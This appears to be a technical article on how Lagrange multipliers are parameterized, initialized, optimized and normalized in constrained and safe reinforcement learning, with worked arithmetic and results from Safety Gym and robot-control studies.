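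A clipped multiplier can also return to exactly zero, which makes dual restarts possible, where the program sets the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds with some margin. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, tested restarts on an image classifier that may use only a set fraction of its internal channels. With a limit of 50 percent, plain updates overshot, and the network ended up using 17 percentage points less than the limit. Restarts removed the overshoot but left the network 2 points above the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noisy measurements can trigger a restart by mistake. An average cost over 30 episodes is noisy, so restarts suit safe reinforcement learning poorly.

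### Starting close to zero

Softplus and the exponential never produce exactly zero, so programmers who want the multiplier to start at zero choose a small value such as 0.001 instead. If the multiplier is updated directly and clipped at zero, starting at 0.001 instead of zero makes almost no difference. With a step size of 0.01 and an excess of 25, each update adds 0.25, so a multiplier that starts at 0.001 passes 1 after four updates.

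In log-space, each update adds ηeλ to the logarithm of λ. When the steps are small, this lowers 1/λ by about ηe. With a cost of 50 and a limit of 25, 1/λ falls by about 0.25 per update, so a multiplier that starts at 0.001 needs about 4,000 updates to reach 1. Softplus needs about the same number because it nearly equals the exponential function when λ is small. Over the 333 epochs of a Safety Gym run at this cost, the log-space multiplier would rise from 0.001 to 0.0011.

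The gradient always has the right sign and the multiplier does eventually move away from zero, but a run of ordinary length ends first. The violations in such a run would look like those of an agent trained without a constraint, and a plot of the multiplier would show a flat line. In log-space, the accounting bound becomes a total excess of about (1/λ_0 − 1/λ_K)/η to go from λ_0 to λ_K. This is 99,900 in the example, compared with 99.9 for clipping. Starting at 0.0005 would double the log-space figure and leave the clipped one almost unchanged.

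A larger starting value is a better remedy than a larger step size. Shortening the climb to 40 updates would require raising the step size from 0.01 to about 1. At λ = 1 and an excess of 25, a single update would then add 25 to log λ and multiply λ by 72 billion. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models on separate ratings of helpfulness and harm, uses the log-space update with the factor λ in the gradient. Its three training rounds started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1, where the factor is between 0.25 and 1. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), by Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, goes further and starts log λ at the top of its permitted range. Multipliers computed with a softmax, as in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), also slow down near zero because their gradient contains a factor of λ.

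A starting value can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to the multiplier or to the stored number from which the multiplier is computed. A stored number of 0 gives a multiplier of 0 with clipping, 0.69 with softplus and 1 in log-space. If a softplus program uses a starting value of 0.001 as the stored number, the multiplier starts at 0.69 and never enters the slow region.

### The exponentiated update

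Another log-space update leaves out the factor λ and adds ηe directly to the logarithm:

new λ = λ exp(ηe)

For small steps, λ now changes by roughly ληe, so the step is proportional to λ instead of λ². Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 takes ln(1,000)/0.25, or 28 updates, in the example where the chain-rule version took 4,000. Starting ten times lower adds only nine or ten updates.

A small change in the loss can produce this version. Lightrun's *[SAC] Potential bug in temperature learning* reposts a user's report about soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy. SAC adjusts the weight on this reward to hold the randomness at a target, so the weight acts as a multiplier. The user noticed that the code multiplied the constraint error by the logarithm of the weight, while the loss in the SAC paper multiplies it by the weight. The slope of the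 code's loss with respect to the logarithm is therefore the error, without the factor λ.

Despite the title of that report, the shorter formula is a method in its own right, known as exponentiated gradient. Kivinen and Warmuth published it in 1997. Every gradient update can be read as a compromise between improving the objective and staying near the old value. The plain update maximizes λe minus (λ − λ_old)²/(2η) over non-negative λ, which yields the usual step and the projection. The exponentiated update replaces the squared distance and maximizes:

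λe − (1/η) (λ ln(λ/λ_old) − λ + λ_old)

Setting the derivative to zero gives e = (1/η) ln(λ/λ_old), which rearranges to the multiplicative rule. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) identifies exponentiated gradient with the function w log w − w, from which this distance follows. For weights that must sum to 1, the distance becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives the update in that setting. The distance depends on relative change, but it is far smaller for a move from 0.01 to 0.02 than for a move from 1 to 2. *Notes on Latent Structure Models and SPIGOT* (2019) points out that every value must be strictly positive, including the first. Under the multiplicative rule, a multiplier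 of zero would stay at zero.

Relative steps are convenient when the reward scale changes. If the programmer multiplies the rewards and the multiplier's starting value by ten, the exponentiated multiplier follows the same path, scaled by ten, with the same step size. To get the same result, clipping needs a step size ten times larger, and the chain-rule log-space update needs one ten times smaller.

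The drawbacks appear when cost far exceeds the limit or when the robot is safe early in training. At a step size of 0.01, the largest possible excess in PointGoal1 would multiply λ by about 17,000 in one update, whereas an epoch without any cost reduces λ by only 22 percent. Because the update has no projection, the total excess always equals ln(λ_K/λ_0)/η. Forty epochs without any cost lower the multiplier from 1 to 0.00005, and returning it to 1 then takes 40 epochs at 25 above the limit. A clipped multiplier would reach zero after four epochs without cost and return to 1 after four epochs at 25 above the limit.

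If no policy can meet the constraint, a log-space multiplier grows exponentially. *Target entropy in discrete SAC Implementation*, a forum post, reports such growth in SAC's weight on randomness. The task was to balance a pole on a cart with two possible actions. The target for randomness was 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, which a policy reaches by choosing both actions with equal probability. The gradient almost always had the same sign, and both the weight and the agent's estimates of future reward grew exponentially. After 40,000 samples, the return had dropped to the level of a random policy. With a target of 0.11, a closely related algorithm learned the task quickly.

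### Adam's rescaled steps

Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced for training neural networks, keeps two running averages for each stored number. Let g = φ'(z)e be the gradient at the current update. With the usual coefficients of 0.9 and 0.999, which are the defaults in the PyTorch software, Adam first updates the averages of the gradient and its square:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 g²

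Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. At update t, Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t. It then moves the stored number by η times the corrected m, divided by the square root of the corrected v. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

With a clipped multiplier and a constant excess of 25, Adam's m is 2.5 and v is 0.625 after the first update. Bias correction changes them to 25 and 625, and 25 divided by the square root of 625 is 1, so the multiplier moves by exactly η. Later updates also move it by η, and a constant excess of 2 or 200 would give the same step, because the size of a constant excess cancels and only its sign affects the update.

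SafePO's documentation gives a starting value of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 with Adam, a cost limit of 25 and an example cost of 50. If the cost stays at 50, which is 25 above the limit, Adam takes 29 updates to bring the multiplier to 1. A plain update with the same step size adds 0.875 each time and takes two. If the cost stays 250 above the limit, Adam still takes 29 updates, over which the cumulative violation is 7,250, whereas a plain update raises the multiplier to 8.75 in one step. When the cost is 1 above the limit, both optimizers raise the multiplier at the same rate, and for smaller excesses Adam is faster.

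Adam therefore replaces the accounting bound with a rough estimate of how many epochs the multiplier needs to reach a given value, based on the distance to that value and the step size. The violation during those epochs depends on how dangerous the policy is. Changing the units of cost does not change the multiplier's speed, and one extreme batch cannot send it into the thousands. However, the multiplier responds no faster to a serious violation than to a mild one.

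A program's published formula may not show how it updates the multiplier. OmniSafe lets the user select the optimizer, but its documentation gives the update as λ plus the step size times the excess of cost over the limit. If the user selects Adam, that formula gives the right direction for the first step, but the size can be far off.

Adam also changes the comparison between parameterizations, because it cancels any constant factor in the gradient, including a small slope. A softplus or log-space multiplier that starts at 0.001 is therefore no longer almost stuck. The number of updates it needs depends on how far the stored number has to move. With softplus, the stored number is −6.91 at λ = 0.001, −2.25 at 0.1, 0.54 at 1 and 4.99 at 5. In log-space, it is −6.91, −2.30, 0 and 1.61 at the same values of λ. Dividing the distance between two stored numbers by a step size of 0.05 gives the approximate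 number of Adam updates.

| Move in λ | Clipped | Softplus | Log-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 1 | 20 | 149 | 138 |
| 1 to 5 | 80 | 89 | 32 |
| 1 to 0.1 | 18 | 56 | 46 |

From a start of 0.001, the log-space multiplier takes 138 of a run's 333 epochs to reach 1, and softplus takes slightly longer. Clipping takes 20. If the balancing value is near 1, the policy may exceed the limit for much of the climb. Between 1 and 5, log-space is faster than clipping, taking 32 updates in either direction instead of 80, so it recovers sooner from a large overshoot. The long climb in log-space is mostly due to the small starting value, and starting at 0.1 would shorten it from 138 updates to 46.

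The table assumes that the gradient of the stored number stays constant, which holds exactly for clipping and for the log-space version without the factor λ. In the chain-rule version, the gradient grows as λ rises. The latest gradients then exceed the long-run average in Adam's denominator, so the steps become larger than η. Going from 0.001 to 1 takes roughly 90 updates instead of 138, and going from 1 to 5 takes about 30. As λ falls, the gradient and the steps shrink, so going from 1 to 0.1 takes roughly 75 updates instead of 46. Softplus deviates from the table in the same direction at small values.

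A very small step size can keep a multiplier trained with Adam almost fixed. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a softplus multiplier, Adam and a step size that falls linearly from 0.00005 to zero. The average step size is 0.000025, so a single stored number would need a run of about 40,000 updates to move by 1. With one update per epoch, such a multiplier would barely move from its starting value.

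### Adam's memory

Adam's two averages cover very different spans of past updates, and each causes its own delay. The average of the gradient, m, mostly reflects the last ten or so updates. Suppose the excess has been 25 for a long time and then drops to −25 because the robot stops entering hazards. After k more updates, m equals 50 × 0.9^k − 25, which turns negative at the seventh update, so the multiplier keeps rising for six epochs after the policy becomes safe. If the cost settles only 5 below the limit, the multiplier rises for about 17 epochs, because a small shortfall takes longer to outweigh the old violations.

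Adam can also delay the multiplier's rise from zero, which weakens one advantage of clipping. A clipped multiplier at zero normally rises in the first epoch above the limit. However, the usual clipping step resets only the multiplier and leaves Adam's averages unchanged. After a long period at 25 below the limit, Adam's gradient average m is close to −25. If the excess then jumps to 25, the multiplier stays at zero for six more epochs.

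Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum, which uses an average gradient instead of the latest one, is equivalent to a controller with a negative proportional term. With an averaging coefficient of 0.9, the multiplier equals its value without momentum minus 9η times the average excess. Stooke and colleagues add a positive proportional term to damp oscillation, so momentum reduces damping. Sohrabi and colleagues call this counter-intuitive because, compared with plain updates, the multiplier rises more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing. Without momentum, the oscillator settles at every α, but averaging the excess over about one time unit makes the swings grow once α exceeds 2.

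Adam's average of the squared gradient, v, covers about 1,000 updates, three times the length of a Safety Gym run, so early violations affect the denominator until the end. With a clipped multiplier, for example, the cost might exceed the limit by 200 for the first ten epochs and by 5 from then on. By epoch 100, m has fallen to 5, but the square root of the corrected v is still about 62. Each update then moves the multiplier by only 8 percent of η, and by about 15 percent at epoch 333. The multiplier barely rises even though the cost is still above the limit, because the current violation is small relative to the early ones. A multiplier that went too high during the first ten epochs would also come down slowly.

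If the excess stays near zero for most of a 300-epoch run and then jumps, Adam's steps instead grow to roughly three times η within about ten updates, because the denominator is still small. The nominal step size η is therefore neither the maximum nor the average size of Adam's steps. Near the limit, the measured excess is mostly noise, and Adam also divides by the size of that noise. Collecting more episodes per batch reduces the noise, which steadies a multiplier updated by plain gradient steps but does not make Adam's random steps smaller.

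### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment in safe reinforcement learning appears to compare clipped, softplus and log-space multipliers with everything else equal. The derivations and update counts are arithmetic, so they hold for any task, but they describe only the multiplier. A slow rise in a log-space multiplier could harm the agent or protect it from an early penalty that would stop it from exploring, depending on how the policy responds.

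The closest controlled evidence concerns the optimizer. Sohrabi and colleagues varied the multiplier's update rule while keeping the multiplier clipped and the model's training fixed. Their image-classification task limited the fraction of channels in use, so a network far below the limit had lost capacity it could have kept. They used a step size of 0.0008, which earlier researchers had chosen for plain updates. With a limit of 30 percent, plain updates ended 13.9 points below the limit with a test accuracy of 86.4 percent, while Adam at the same nominal step size ended 2.6 points below it with 87.4 percent. Both overshot early in training, but Adam's multiplier fell quickly once the network met the limit.

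That result probably won't transfer directly to Safety Gym. The excess in the image task is less than 1, so Adam takes larger steps than the plain update at the same learning rate. In a robot task with an excess of 25, Adam's steps are 25 times smaller than the plain ones, so recovery could be slower instead of faster. The image task also measures its constraint without noise, and nothing in it corresponds to a robot learning to stand still.

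Adam's own step size was hard to tune. At 0.00001 the network finished 21.7 points above the 30 percent limit. At 0.0001 it finished 6.3 points below, at 0.01 it finished 0.7 points below, and at 0.08 it finished 5.5 points below. Test accuracy fell from 88.0 percent at 0.0001 to 85.5 percent at 0.01 and 81.4 percent at 0.08, so the setting that came closest to the limit was not the most accurate. Changing the momentum of non-adaptive updates helped little. For every coefficient between −0.9 and 0.9, the network ended 13 to 17 points below the limit.

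Sohrabi and colleagues tuned each method by grid search on a small classification problem with 70 multipliers and a known solution. Plain updates, momentum and Adam all kept oscillating, and only a controller with a positive proportional term reached the correct multipliers. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the data correctly, so oscillating multipliers do not necessarily harm the trained model. In safe reinforcement learning, however, the oscillations would add to the cumulative violation.

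For the choice between softplus and the exponential, the nearest evidence comes from the learned temperatures and scales of prediction models, which must also stay positive. Hamilton, Shelhamer and Freeman (2020), in *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should Be a Likelihood*, had networks predict these values and found the exponential unstable. Momentum carried a temperature too far towards zero, the next updates threw it towards infinity, and there the gradient vanished and training could not recover. They switched to a softplus with a small constant s added, rescaled so that a stored number of 0 gives 1:

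φ(z) = (ln(1 + exp(z)) + s) / (ln 2 + s)

Without the constant, training frequently diverged in a test on an image classifier. The failure at infinity is specific to temperatures, since the gradient of a log-space multiplier grows with λ instead of vanishing. But a log-space multiplier can also overshoot towards zero, and it would then be slow to return. The added constant would only partly help. With s = 0.2, the multiplier could never fall below 0.22, so some penalty would always remain. But the slope would still shrink as the stored number became more negative, so plain updates would leave that region slowly.

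Yu and colleagues replace the multiplier step with a ternary search, which finds the best multiplier for their smoothed objective at each update by repeatedly discarding a third of the remaining interval. Their method therefore has no multiplier learning rate for a parameterization or an optimizer to rescale, but the strength of the smoothing must be tuned instead.

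## Dividing the objective by one plus the multiplier

The parameterization and the optimizer determine how the multiplier changes during training. Much public code also changes how the multiplier affects the policy, by dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ. This keeps a large multiplier from causing very large policy updates. The division's other effects depend on the rest of the training code.

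### A weighted average of reward and cost

The normalized objective can be written in two ways:

(J_r − λ J_c) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u) J_r − u J_c, with u = λ / (1 + λ)

The cost limit d does not appear because a constant does not affect which policy is best. The weights 1 − u and u sum to 1, and u rises from 0 towards 1 as λ grows. At a fixed λ, the division scales every policy's score by the same positive factor, so the best policy stays the same.

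Dividing the objective by 1 + λ changes the size of the policy gradient. Without division, the gradient is ∇J_r − λ∇J_c, which can grow in proportion to λ. With division, it is a weighted average of ∇J_r and −∇J_c, so it is never longer than the longer of the two. If both have length 1 and λ is 20, the gradient can have a length of up to 21 without division and at most 1 with it.

For example, suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal. Driving through the hazard has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1, while driving around it has reward and cost advantages of −1 each. The table gives the combined advantages.

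| λ | u | Through, undivided | Through, divided | Around, undivided | Around, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −17 | −0.81 | 19 | 0.90 |

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the signs the same, so with or without it, PPO trains the robot to drive through the hazard at λ = 1 and around it at λ = 20. The division changes only how strongly PPO trains the robot toward each path.

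Each further increase in the multiplier also changes the divided objective less. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to u, but raising it from 20 to 21 adds only 0.002.

### When the division changes training

With plain gradient steps, dividing the objective by 1 + λ is equivalent to dividing the policy's learning rate by 1 + λ. The linear rule of Chen and colleagues, which sets that learning rate to H₁/(λ + H₂), does this when H₂ = 1. The smaller steps prevent abrupt policy changes at high λ, but they also slow the policy's response to the multiplier. In the oscillator, the policy near the solution moves 1 + λ* times more slowly, and the multiplier rate at which oscillation begins falls by the same factor. With a balancing value λ* of 1, that rate falls from 1/4 to 1/8.

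Most PPO code trains the policy with Adam, which cancels any constant factor in the gradient. TRPO is just as insensitive to such a factor, because it sets the length of each update by how far the policy's action probabilities may move. If λ were constant and the objective contained no other terms, dividing by 1 + λ would make almost no difference to either method.

In practice λ changes, and Adam adapts slowly. Suppose the cost gradient dominates and λ jumps from 2 to 20. The undivided gradient becomes ten times longer, while Adam's denominator still reflects the shorter gradients. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 policy steps. Dividing by 1 + λ limits the gradient's growth to 43 percent.

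When the multiplier falls from 20 to 2, the effect lasts longer. Without division, Adam's steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size and are still below a fifth of it after 1,000 policy steps. Stooke and colleagues took eight policy steps per batch, so at that rate the steps would stay small for more than 125 multiplier updates. The robot would be slow to return to earning reward after the penalty had fallen. TRPO avoids both problems because it sets the size of each update from scratch.

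Programs often add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration, after dividing the rest of the objective by 1 + λ. This makes the bonus 1 + λ times as strong relative to the other terms, so the best policy becomes more random. For example, with a bonus coefficient of 0.01 and λ = 20, multiplying the whole objective by 21 gives J_r − 20 J_c plus 0.21 times the entropy. A program can avoid strengthening the bonus by dividing it as well, or can leave it out.

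The division also matters when the policy shares an update with the critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost. In FSRL, a public library for safe reinforcement learning, the division is on by default and applies only to the policy's loss. The code then adds the critics' loss, with a default weight of 0.25, and a single optimizer updates all the networks. Users can also turn on gradient clipping, which shortens the combined gradient when it exceeds a set length.

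When the policy and critic gradients are clipped together, a large policy gradient can greatly shrink the critic gradient. If the policy gradient has length 20, the critic gradient has length 1 and the maximum combined length is 0.5, clipping reduces the critic gradient to 0.025. Dividing the policy gradient by 1 + λ = 21 before clipping leaves the critic gradient with a length of 0.36. Adam would undo most of a constant reduction, but not one that varies with λ.

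Adam cannot undo the imbalance if the policy and the critics share network layers, as in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Each shared parameter receives the sum of a policy gradient and a critic gradient. Without the division, the policy gradient can be much larger than the critic gradient at λ = 20, and Adam rescales only their sum, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

### The multiplier's own gradient

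The division belongs only in the policy's objective. Automatic differentiation makes it easy to get this wrong, because a programmer can write the normalized objective once and ask the software for its gradient with respect to both the policy and λ. Including the limit, and with e = J_c − d for the excess cost, the derivative with respect to λ is:

d/dλ [(J_r − λe) / (1 + λ)] = −(J_r + e) / (1 + λ)²

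A descent step therefore raises λ whenever the return plus the excess cost (cost minus the limit) is positive. A robot with a return of 20 and a cost of 20 is within the limit of 25, but the sum is 15, so λ rises. At that return, λ would stop rising only if the cost fell to 5. Early in training, a robot might have a return of −30 and a cost of 50. The sum is then −5, so λ falls even though the cost is twice the limit. At λ = 20, the denominator also makes the step 441 times smaller.

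A program that mistakenly updates the multiplier λ with the normalized objective solves a different problem. With the cost limit d included, that objective is a weighted average of the return J_r and the unused cost allowance d − J_c. Minimizing it over λ puts all the weight on whichever is smaller, so training maximizes the smaller of the two. This is not meaningful because return and cost have different units. If the objective omits d, the multiplier's update does not depend on the limit.

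The error is easy to avoid. OmniSafe updates the multiplier from the average episode cost, then converts it to an ordinary number before combining and dividing the advantages, so no gradient can reach the multiplier through them. Bohez and colleagues keep the multiplier in the differentiable objective but compute its gradient only from the constraint term in the numerator.

### Bohez and colleagues: a lower limit on reward

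An early version of the division comes from robot control, where the constraint was on task success. Bohez and colleagues wanted to stop robots from switching rapidly between extreme motor commands, which wastes energy and wears out hardware. They minimized a cost such as motor force while requiring the average reward to stay above a limit. The multiplier therefore weights the reward. With Q_r and Q_c for the predicted future reward and cost of an action, and V for the required value, the objective is:

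(λ (Q_r − V) − Q_c) / (1 + λ), with λ = exp(z)

At the start of training the robot cannot do the task, so it violates the constraint and λ can grow very large. Bohez and colleagues introduced the division because large swings in the combined value can destabilize training. They also bounded z and started it at its maximum, where the weight on cost, 1/(1 + λ), equals a small number ε. If ε were 0.001, for example, λ would start at 999. The robot first learns the task and later learns to save energy.

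Copying that starting value into Safety Gym would have the opposite effect, because λ weights the cost there. Starting λ at its maximum would train the robot almost entirely to avoid hazards, which it can do by standing still.

The first experiments used three simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, making a humanoid stand, and making a humanoid walk. The reward per step was at most 1, and the constrained agent had to average at least 0.9. The comparison agents trained either on task reward alone or on the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control. The table gives average reward and average control penalty over whole episodes.

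| Task | Constrained | Task reward only | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.891 / 0.302 | 0.885 / 1.918 | 0.895 / 0.733 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.961 / 5.608 | 0.964 / 37.19 | 0.952 / 27.52 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.869 / 21.60 | 0.953 / 26.84 | 0.957 / 29.57 |

On the standing task, the constrained agent cut the control penalty by 80 percent compared with the original reward and lost no task reward. The walking humanoid earned somewhat less reward, because it could save effort by slowing down. Its average reward of 0.869 includes the time it needs to get up. Over the second half of the episode it averaged 0.903, just above the limit.

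A second set of experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which had to hold a minimum speed on rough ground using as little motor power as possible. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the constrained agent exceeded the target by 0.05 and used 143 watts. Bohez and colleagues also tried four fixed penalty weights. The robot stood still with the largest weight, and the best of the others exceeded the target by 0.13 at 251 watts. The advantage was smaller for slow walking. At a target of 0.1, one fixed weight came within 0.01 of the target at 104 watts, while the constrained agent used 127.

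The Minitaur runs also show that the division does not prevent oscillation. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly on little power and too fast on a lot of power, and took a long time to settle. Bohez and colleagues got much steadier speeds by using a neural network to compute the multiplier from the robot's current state.

Finally, they trained a real robot arm to move a cube to target positions while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95 percent of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, all the weight was on visibility. It then shifted to about 80 percent on reaching the targets and 20 percent on visibility, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.25. Visibility stayed nearly constant during this shift.

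None of these experiments compares runs with and without the division. With a single multiplier, the division is unlikely to have a large effect. For each batch, the policy-training method searches for the action probabilities with the highest predicted value within a fixed average distance from the old policy, and dividing all values by the same number does not change which probabilities those are. If the multiplier varies by situation, however, each situation has its own divisor, and situations with a large λ get a smaller share of the permitted policy change.

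### Controlling the weight directly

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ because a large λ can change the policy's parameters too much in one update. They do this in all their Safety Gym runs, including those of the traditional Lagrangian baseline, so their experiments cannot measure the division's effect. But the baseline still overshot and oscillated in most environments, so the division does not eliminate oscillation in Safety Gym either.

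They also keep separate critics for reward and cost. Tessler and colleagues had trained a single critic on the combined signal, which changes whenever λ does. Separate critics need no retraining when λ changes, because λ only affects how their predictions are combined.

Stooke and colleagues suggest, but do not test, controlling u = λ/(1 + λ) instead of λ. The policy gradient is linear in u, so a given change in u shifts the same amount of weight from reward to cost anywhere in the range. At u = 1, the policy would ignore reward completely. The corresponding change in λ is larger when λ is larger. Adding 0.01 to u raises λ from 0 to about 0.01, but from 20 to about 25.6. Controlling u would therefore move λ slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large, somewhat like log-space, but unlike log-space it could reach λ = 0 and leave it without delay.

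### Several constraints

With several constraints, the natural divisor is one plus the sum of the multipliers, which is what FSRL uses. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach nearly the same formula from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1. Constraint k gets the weight:

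w_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The number a belongs to the main objective, which gets the remaining weight. If a is 0 and λ_k = exp(z_k), then w_k is λ_k divided by one plus the sum of the multipliers. With a single constraint, w_1 is u with a log-space multiplier, as in Bohez and colleagues. To update z_k, Roy and colleagues differentiate only w_k times the violation of constraint k, so the return does not enter the multiplier's gradient.

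They tested the normalization on video game characters that had to reach a goal while obeying rules such as staying out of lava. In the test, the agent faced an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps and a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. Without normalization, the multiplier kept growing, the critics' prediction errors diverged and performance collapsed. With softmax weights, the multiplier and the critics' errors stayed bounded.

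This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the division. It also shows that Adam alone is not always enough, because Roy and colleagues trained every network with it. Their runs don't separate two of the effects described earlier: the multiplier grew for millions of steps, and the entropy bonus was outside the weights, so without normalization its relative strength shrank as λ grew. Replacing the multiplier with a softmax also changes how the weights move, so the comparison varies more than the scale of the objective. The test is an extreme case, because the constraint was impossible to satisfy for three quarters of training. An upper cap on an ordinary multiplier might also have prevented the collapse.

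In experiments with five constraints, the agent could solve the task while satisfying each constraint on its own, but with all five at once it learned to satisfy the constraints and never reach the goal. Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to the normalization, which leaves little weight on the main objective while the agent is still looking for a policy that satisfies every constraint. Five multipliers of 4 give the reward a weight of 1/21, the same as one multiplier of 20. However, the division does not change the ratio of reward to penalties, so undivided multipliers of the same size would outweigh the reward just as much if Adam rescaled the gradient.

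To fix this, they added a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. While the agent falls short of this, the weight of the new constraint rises, and the main reward uses that weight if it is larger than its own. With this addition, the agent satisfied all the constraints and learned the task. In a larger game world with four behavioural constraints, the same method succeeded after up to 50 million steps.

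Any shared divisor also makes each constraint's weight depend on the other constraints' multipliers. Suppose one multiplier stays at 1 while another rises from 0 to 5. Dividing by one plus their sum then reduces the first constraint's weight from 0.5 to 0.14. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds a related problem in GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt with a group of others and divides by the spread of their scores. If the program combines reward and costs before this step, raising one multiplier widens the spread and shrinks the contribution of every other term. Standardizing each signal before combining them gave steadier multipliers.

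### The gradient-ratio factor

Dividing by 1 + λ suits problems where reward and cost have comparable scales. If the balancing value of λ is 0.01, the divisor is close to 1 and the division has almost no effect. Multiplying the rewards by 10,000 raises the balancing value to 100, so u = λ/(1 + λ) must reach 0.99 before the penalty is strong enough.

Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence on the reward scale with a factor β on the cost gradient:

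policy gradient = (1 − u) ∇J_r − u β ∇J_c, with β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

The double bars denote the length of a gradient. If the reward gradient has length 10 and the cost gradient has length 0.5, β is 20, and the two terms have equal length at λ = 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes both β and the reward gradient ten times larger. For any given λ, this makes the policy gradient ten times longer without changing its direction, and Adam cancels the change in length.

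The factor β also moves the balancing value of λ to 1. At the best policy within the limit, the gradient of J_r − λ*J_c is zero, so ∇J_r equals λ* times ∇J_c. β, the ratio of their lengths, therefore equals λ*, and λ itself only has to be 1. Stooke and colleagues, who found little guidance on the starting value in earlier theory, call 1 an obvious choice for this reason. In practice the equality is only approximate, because noise lengthens both measured gradients. They smoothed β with a moving average that keeps 90 percent of its old value at each update.

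One experiment tested the 1/(1 + multiplier) factor in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The multiplier had a proportional term in addition to the usual accumulating term. Without the factor, the three runs differed greatly. Multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the settings of the multiplier's controller by ten, and the multiplier in that run had not reached its full value when training ended. With the factor, costs, returns and multipliers were nearly identical across all three reward scales.

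Further runs without the proportional term, in PointGoal1 and with the four-legged robot in DoggoGoal2, gave similar results. Stooke and colleagues also measured how far the policy's action probabilities would move if it trained on reward alone or on cost alone, and used the ratio of those distances as β. This also worked, but the runs were less uniform.

These experiments support using the factor to correct for reward scale, but they do not test the recommended starting value. All the runs started at λ0 = 0, the only value that scaling the rewards does not affect. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later adopted the factor and started their learned multipliers at 1. They set the entropy bonus to zero, so the division could not strengthen it.

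The factor has a side effect that the oscillator makes visible. There the reward gradient is 1 − y and the cost gradient is 1, so β is 1 − y as long as the excess y is below 1. The policy's equation becomes:

y' = (1 − y)(1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1 the policy stops changing regardless of its cost, because β adjusts until the two gradients cancel. Above 1 the cost keeps falling, and below 1 it keeps rising. The system has lost the damping that used to bring it to rest, so with the basic multiplier update the cost would oscillate around the limit indefinitely. Smoothing β restores some damping, as does a proportional term like the one in the main reward-scaling test.

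The factor β also changes the effect of a fixed λ. Without the factor, λ = 2 weights each unit of cost as two units of reward throughout training, whereas with it the weight is 2β, which changes as the policy learns. Spoor and colleagues used the factor in all their models, including those with a fixed multiplier.

A simpler way to remove the effect of reward scale is to standardize the reward and cost advantages separately before combining them. FSRL does this by default, subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards by ten then leaves the reward advantages unchanged, and the multiplier is applied to two signals of equal spread. As with β, the effective weight on cost in the original units varies from batch to batch. When a robot rarely enters hazards, its cost advantages have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies both the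 few real differences and the noise in the critic's predictions.

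## Experiments that vary the step size or the starting value

Mathematical analysis predicts that a faster multiplier reduces violations and that the starting value matters most when the multiplier is slow. Several research groups have tested the first prediction by training agents with different step sizes. There is much less evidence on the second.

### The sweep in four Safety Gym tasks

Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier step size from at least about 0.0001 to 0.1 in four Safety Gym tasks. They trained the simple Point robot in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and the wheeled Car in CarButton1 with a limit of 50. The four-legged Doggo had a limit of 50 in DoggoGoal2 and 200 in DoggoButton1. Each result is an average over four runs. The multiplier started at 0 and followed the basic update, with the projection at zero and without Adam.

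Each round of training collected 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulators, or 13,312 steps in total. The DoggoButton1 runs lasted 40 million steps, so the multiplier received about 3,000 updates, nine times as many as in the original Safety Gym benchmark. Small step sizes therefore had far more updates in which to take effect.

In DoggoGoal2, the cost swung slowly and widely around the limit when the step size was small. As the step size increased, the swings became shorter and smaller until they disappeared, and the cumulative violation fell. The accounting bound implies that raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 requires a cumulative violation of at least 10,000 at a step size of 0.0001, but only 10 at 0.1. However, the largest steps lowered the return. With the basic update, no step size combined a high return with a low cumulative violation.

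These step sizes do not carry over directly to other programs. Stooke and colleagues scaled the cost by 1/10, so a program that uses raw costs would need different values to get the same behaviour. The scale of the rewards also matters, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the step size by ten.

### Why the fastest multiplier lost return

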